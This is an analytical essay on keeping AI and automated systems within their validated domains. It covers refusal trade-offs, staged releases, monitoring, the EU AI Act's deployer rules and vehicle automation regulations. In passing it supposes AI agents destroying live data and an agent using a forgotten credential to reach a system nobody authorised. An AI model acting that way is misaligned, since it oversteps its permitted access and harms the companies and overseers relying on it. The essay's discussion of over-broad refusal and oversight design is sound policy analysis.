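Suppose a system fails on 8 per cent of tasks outside its validated domain, and its maker blocks 100 such tasks. People who do the tasks by hand fail on 5 per cent, while people who use an unrestricted tool fail on 15 per cent. If people use the other tool for 10 of the 100 tasks, there will be 6 failures, compared with 8 if the maker had not blocked them. If they use it for 50, there will be 10 failures.

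The break-even share *s\** is

*s\** = (*r_out* − *h*) / (*u* − *h*)

Here *r_out* is the blocked system's failure rate, *h* is the failure rate of people working by hand, and *u* is the other tool's failure rate. In this example, *s\** is (8 − 5) / (15 − 5), or 30 per cent. If the other tool is no worse than the blocked system, and people working by hand fail less often than that system, the limit cannot add failures, however many people switch. If people working by hand failed 12 per cent of the time instead, the limit would add failures even if nobody switched.

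The calculation changes if people take all their work elsewhere. Suppose each user has 20 tasks, only one of them outside the domain. On the other 19, the restricted system fails 0.5 per cent of the time and its rival fails 2 per cent of the time. A user who stays and does the blocked task by hand has 0.03 fewer failures on average. A user who leaves has about 0.36 more, which cancels the benefit from about 12 users who stay. Makers therefore have good reason to keep refusals narrow and to help with the permitted part of a mixed request.

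Some people can switch to another system much more easily than others. A driver who cannot activate Super Cruise on a road will probably just steer, because the car has no second system to try. An office worker whose chatbot refuses a task can open another one in seconds, or run a model on a personal computer. The possibility that users will switch is a stronger argument against one maker enforcing limits alone than against a law that binds all makers, although a law would not remove models that people have already downloaded.

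A maker could measure the effect of a limit by introducing it for a randomly chosen half of its customers and comparing the total harm in the two groups, including harm from other tools. If it counted only failures of its own product, almost any limit would look successful, because its records would omit the failures people had after switching to other tools. Employers are better placed to run such a trial, because they can often see which tools their staff use and which work someone had to redo.

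The trial would need roughly 350,000 tasks in each group to detect a fall in serious failures from 1 to 0.8 per 1,000 tasks, and more if a few people did most of the tasks. A smaller study could follow people after a refusal and record whether they did the same task by hand, used another tool or gave up. Researchers would then need to test the other tools on the blocked tasks to estimate *u*.

If DJI's block had been pushing pilots towards other brands, those brands' share of unauthorised flights in the former no-fly zones should have fallen after DJI lifted its block in January 2025. Testing this would require identification signals from the drones.

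### Testing an extension before switching it on

Instead of blocking use outside the old domain, a maker can test the new conditions before it releases a capability extension. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose a procedure for robots whose skills arrive as separate software modules. A new version has to pass four checks:

- **Interface:** the robot's planning software can still call the module correctly.
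- **Policy:** the existing safety rules still constrain what it does.
- **Behaviour:** it has not picked up unsafe ways of acting.
- **Recovery:** the robot can still stop safely or return to the old version.

The new version first runs in an isolated test environment, then in "shadow" mode alongside the old one. If it passes, the system activates it, keeps monitoring it, and can switch back to the old one.

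In a simulation with six rounds of upgrades, repeated 15 times, robots that installed every new version directly completed 72.9 per cent of tasks, but by the final round 60 per cent of their activations were unsafe. Robots that followed the full procedure completed 67.4 per cent and had no unsafe activations. Shadow mode also revealed problems that the isolated tests had missed, which made up 40 per cent of the upgrade regressions.

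The procedure thus lowered task success by about 5.5 percentage points, which seems reasonable if unsafe activations can injure someone. But if each round counts as one upgrade, the true rate of unsafe activations could still be about 3 per cent, even though none occurred in 90 upgrades. Rollback also failed in about a fifth of the cases where behaviour drifted after activation. The simulation had no human users, so it could not show whether people would give an upgraded robot new kinds of work.

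Testing only the product that changed can miss effects on other systems that use its output. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and passes the score to two others, one that recommends anaesthetic doses and one that monitors patients on the ward for deterioration. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but its scores no longer mean quite what they did when the other two were tested. Those two may now be running outside their validated domains, even though their software is unchanged and staff use them as before.

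### Staged release and monitoring

Under an approach called validated deployment, developers choose an AI agent's tests according to its autonomy, its abilities and the sensitivity of the work. They also decide in advance what would justify releasing, updating or withdrawing it. An agent might first draft refunds for a person to approve, then issue small ones by itself once its record is good enough, and lose that permission if errors increase.

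Releasing an extension to a few users first can reveal a shift in use before the extension reaches everyone. This is less useful for detecting rare harms. If an agent destroys important data once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has only about a one in ten chance of revealing the problem. Early users may also be more skilled than later ones.

Makers can monitor shifts in use even with a detector too inaccurate to justify refusing individual tasks. The detector in the earlier example flags 14 per cent of all tasks when 5 per cent lie outside the domain. If the share outside the domain grows to 15 per cent, it flags 22 per cent. Over a few thousand tasks, that difference is easy to see, even though many individual flags are wrong. The maker can then test the new uses or restrict them, without having interrupted anyone because of a single doubtful flag.

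This works only if the detector's error rates stay stable, and some new uses may do damage before the maker responds. The maker must also keep records of how people use the system, which many hospitals and companies would reasonably resist.

### Qualified users and liability

A maker can let qualified users lift a limit, as DJI did for pilots with permission. The fentanyl programme showed that checking only for enrolment is a weak safeguard. Asking the user for a reason each time would be more useful, because it makes people consider the particular case and leaves a record like the one the Quebec researchers used to compare outcomes. If the system asks too often, people may type anything to get past it.

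Another option is to make whoever widens the use legally responsible for the result. This requires no detector and allows unusual but valuable uses. It also gives companies a reason to test a product before they extend it to new work. But compensation comes after the injury, and a user may be unable to pay it or may not have known that the use was untested. Liability is even harder to assign when an agent finds a forgotten credential and uses it to reach a new system without anyone deciding that it should.

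### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and education, and systems in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose.

Under the Act, the maker of a high-risk system, called the provider, must assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must first reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, and only then rely on safeguards and information for users. A company that uses the system, called a deployer, must follow the instructions. The Act favours built-in protection over warnings, but it does not generally require a system to refuse work outside its validated domain.

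A deployer can also take on the provider's duties. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens when the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr describes a retailer that bought software to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. If its personnel department starts using the software to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds video analysis, these changes together are likely to count as a substantial modification.

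The law is less clear if the retailer merely extends the same software to all its vacancies, changes the scoring weights, or receives a new underlying model from the vendor. The uncertainty about extending it to all vacancies matters because use can spread gradually in this way without any technical change. Changes that the maker anticipated in the first assessment generally do not count as substantial modifications, which gives makers a reason to plan and test them early.

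The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| New ban on certain systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
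| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

The rules on when a deployer becomes a provider are among those postponed, so a company that turns a general assistant into a recruitment tool today does not yet take on a provider's duties. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. An upgrade can therefore bring an old system under the Act, but a change in how people use it is not by itself a design change. The exemption also gives makers a reason not to improve an old design, even when the improvement would make it safer.

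The 2026 amendments specify what the original provider must give a company that takes over its duties, including technical documents, known limitations and access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores the prohibition would have all the duties of a provider, but no right under this provision to be told where the system fails. This may deter some companies, but those that go ahead will know less about the dangers.

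The maker of a general-purpose assistant may not be able to avoid high-risk status just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. According to Enzai, an AI governance company, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat such an exclusion as insufficient if the maker's examples or marketing promote the excluded uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it may be hard to rebut. A maker would probably have a better case if its assistant refused to rank job applicants than if its terms merely prohibited that use.

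Agents fit this scheme badly. Schnurr notes that an agent connected to a company's systems may do high-risk work although nobody deployed it for that purpose, whereas Article 25 is written for cases where someone changed the purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox says the draft guidelines cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would help to classify the system but would not settle who is responsible. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter duties, but the wording of Article 25 does show the gap he describes.

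The new ban comes closest to requiring domain enforcement. It covers systems made to generate this material and systems without adequate safeguards that can foreseeably and repeatedly generate it. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the regulation's examples include refusal training, filters and restrictions on use. Legislators had an unusually easy case, because generating these images is more clearly harmful than most untested uses, the victims are third parties, and blocking the images takes little away from legitimate users.

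For other high-risk systems, makers still lack most of the technical standards they need to show that they comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared.

### Vehicle rules under the UN and in the United States

The AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle law. UN Regulation No 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road. The system may activate only on motorways and similar roads. When it is about to leave its permitted conditions, it must signal the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts bringing the car to a stop. This answers much of the objection that enforcement means stopping abruptly.

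An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h. A manufacturer needs approval to use the higher limit, so an authority examines the extension before drivers receive it.

The UN rules for Level 2, in Regulation No 171, are looser, since a manufacturer may leave some system boundaries undetected if it can justify doing so. This is reasonable if the driver is watching the road, but it protects inattentive drivers least.

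In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes after it finds a defect. When the NTSB asked for a way to check that makers limit Level 2 systems to suitable conditions, NHTSA replied that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method" and would act if it found that a system "did not perform as designed". That standard can miss use outside a system's intended conditions. At Williston, Autopilot did not detect crossing traffic, but it had never been designed to.

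NHTSA's enforcement guidance is broader. The agency tells makers to account for foreseeable misuse and warns that a system may be unreasonably dangerous if it does not account for distracted drivers. The 2023 Autopilot recall showed that NHTSA could act on such concerns, but it came more than seven years after the Williston crash. It also still left the choice of road to drivers, in line with Tesla's position. In 2026, after the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB was still recommending federal guidelines.

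The American approach lets makers release useful features sooner and does not require regulators to predict every limit. One drawback is that people are hurt before the agency has enough evidence to act. The UN approach seems better for a boundary that a car can easily detect, such as a road with crossing traffic, because checking it in advance is a small burden compared with waiting for a pattern of deaths.

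### When each approach looks right

A hard limit is most attractive when the system can reliably detect it, a failure would hurt strangers, and people stopped by the limit would do something safer instead. The judgements below about particular cases depend on these three conditions.

| Case | Can the system detect the limit? | Who may be harmed? | What would people do instead? | Approach that looks best |
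|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car on a road with junctions | Yes, with a good map | Driver and other road users | Steer themselves | Refuse to activate |
| Coding agent about to delete live data | Usually, from the command and the system it affects | The company and its customers | Delete by hand, or use a less restricted agent | Block by default, let an authorised person approve, and delay permanent deletion |
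| General assistant asked to rank job applicants | Often, but people can rephrase the request | Applicants | Open another assistant | A rule for all providers, with responsibility for the employer |
| Untested drug for a patient with no approved option | Only with good medical records | Mainly the patient | Go without treatment | Leave it to doctor and patient, and record the reason and result |
| Medical notes that clinicians have stopped checking | Poorly | Patients | Write notes by hand | Monitor use and test clinicians with planted errors |

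Better evidence could change these answers. A coding agent's maker should prefer limits that an authorised person can lift quickly if people who lose access mostly turn to a more dangerous agent, but a stricter block would be justified if most of them do the work carefully by hand. If clinicians make more serious errors in handwritten notes than they miss in automated ones, restricting the note-writing tool would harm patients, even though clinicians have stopped checking its notes properly.
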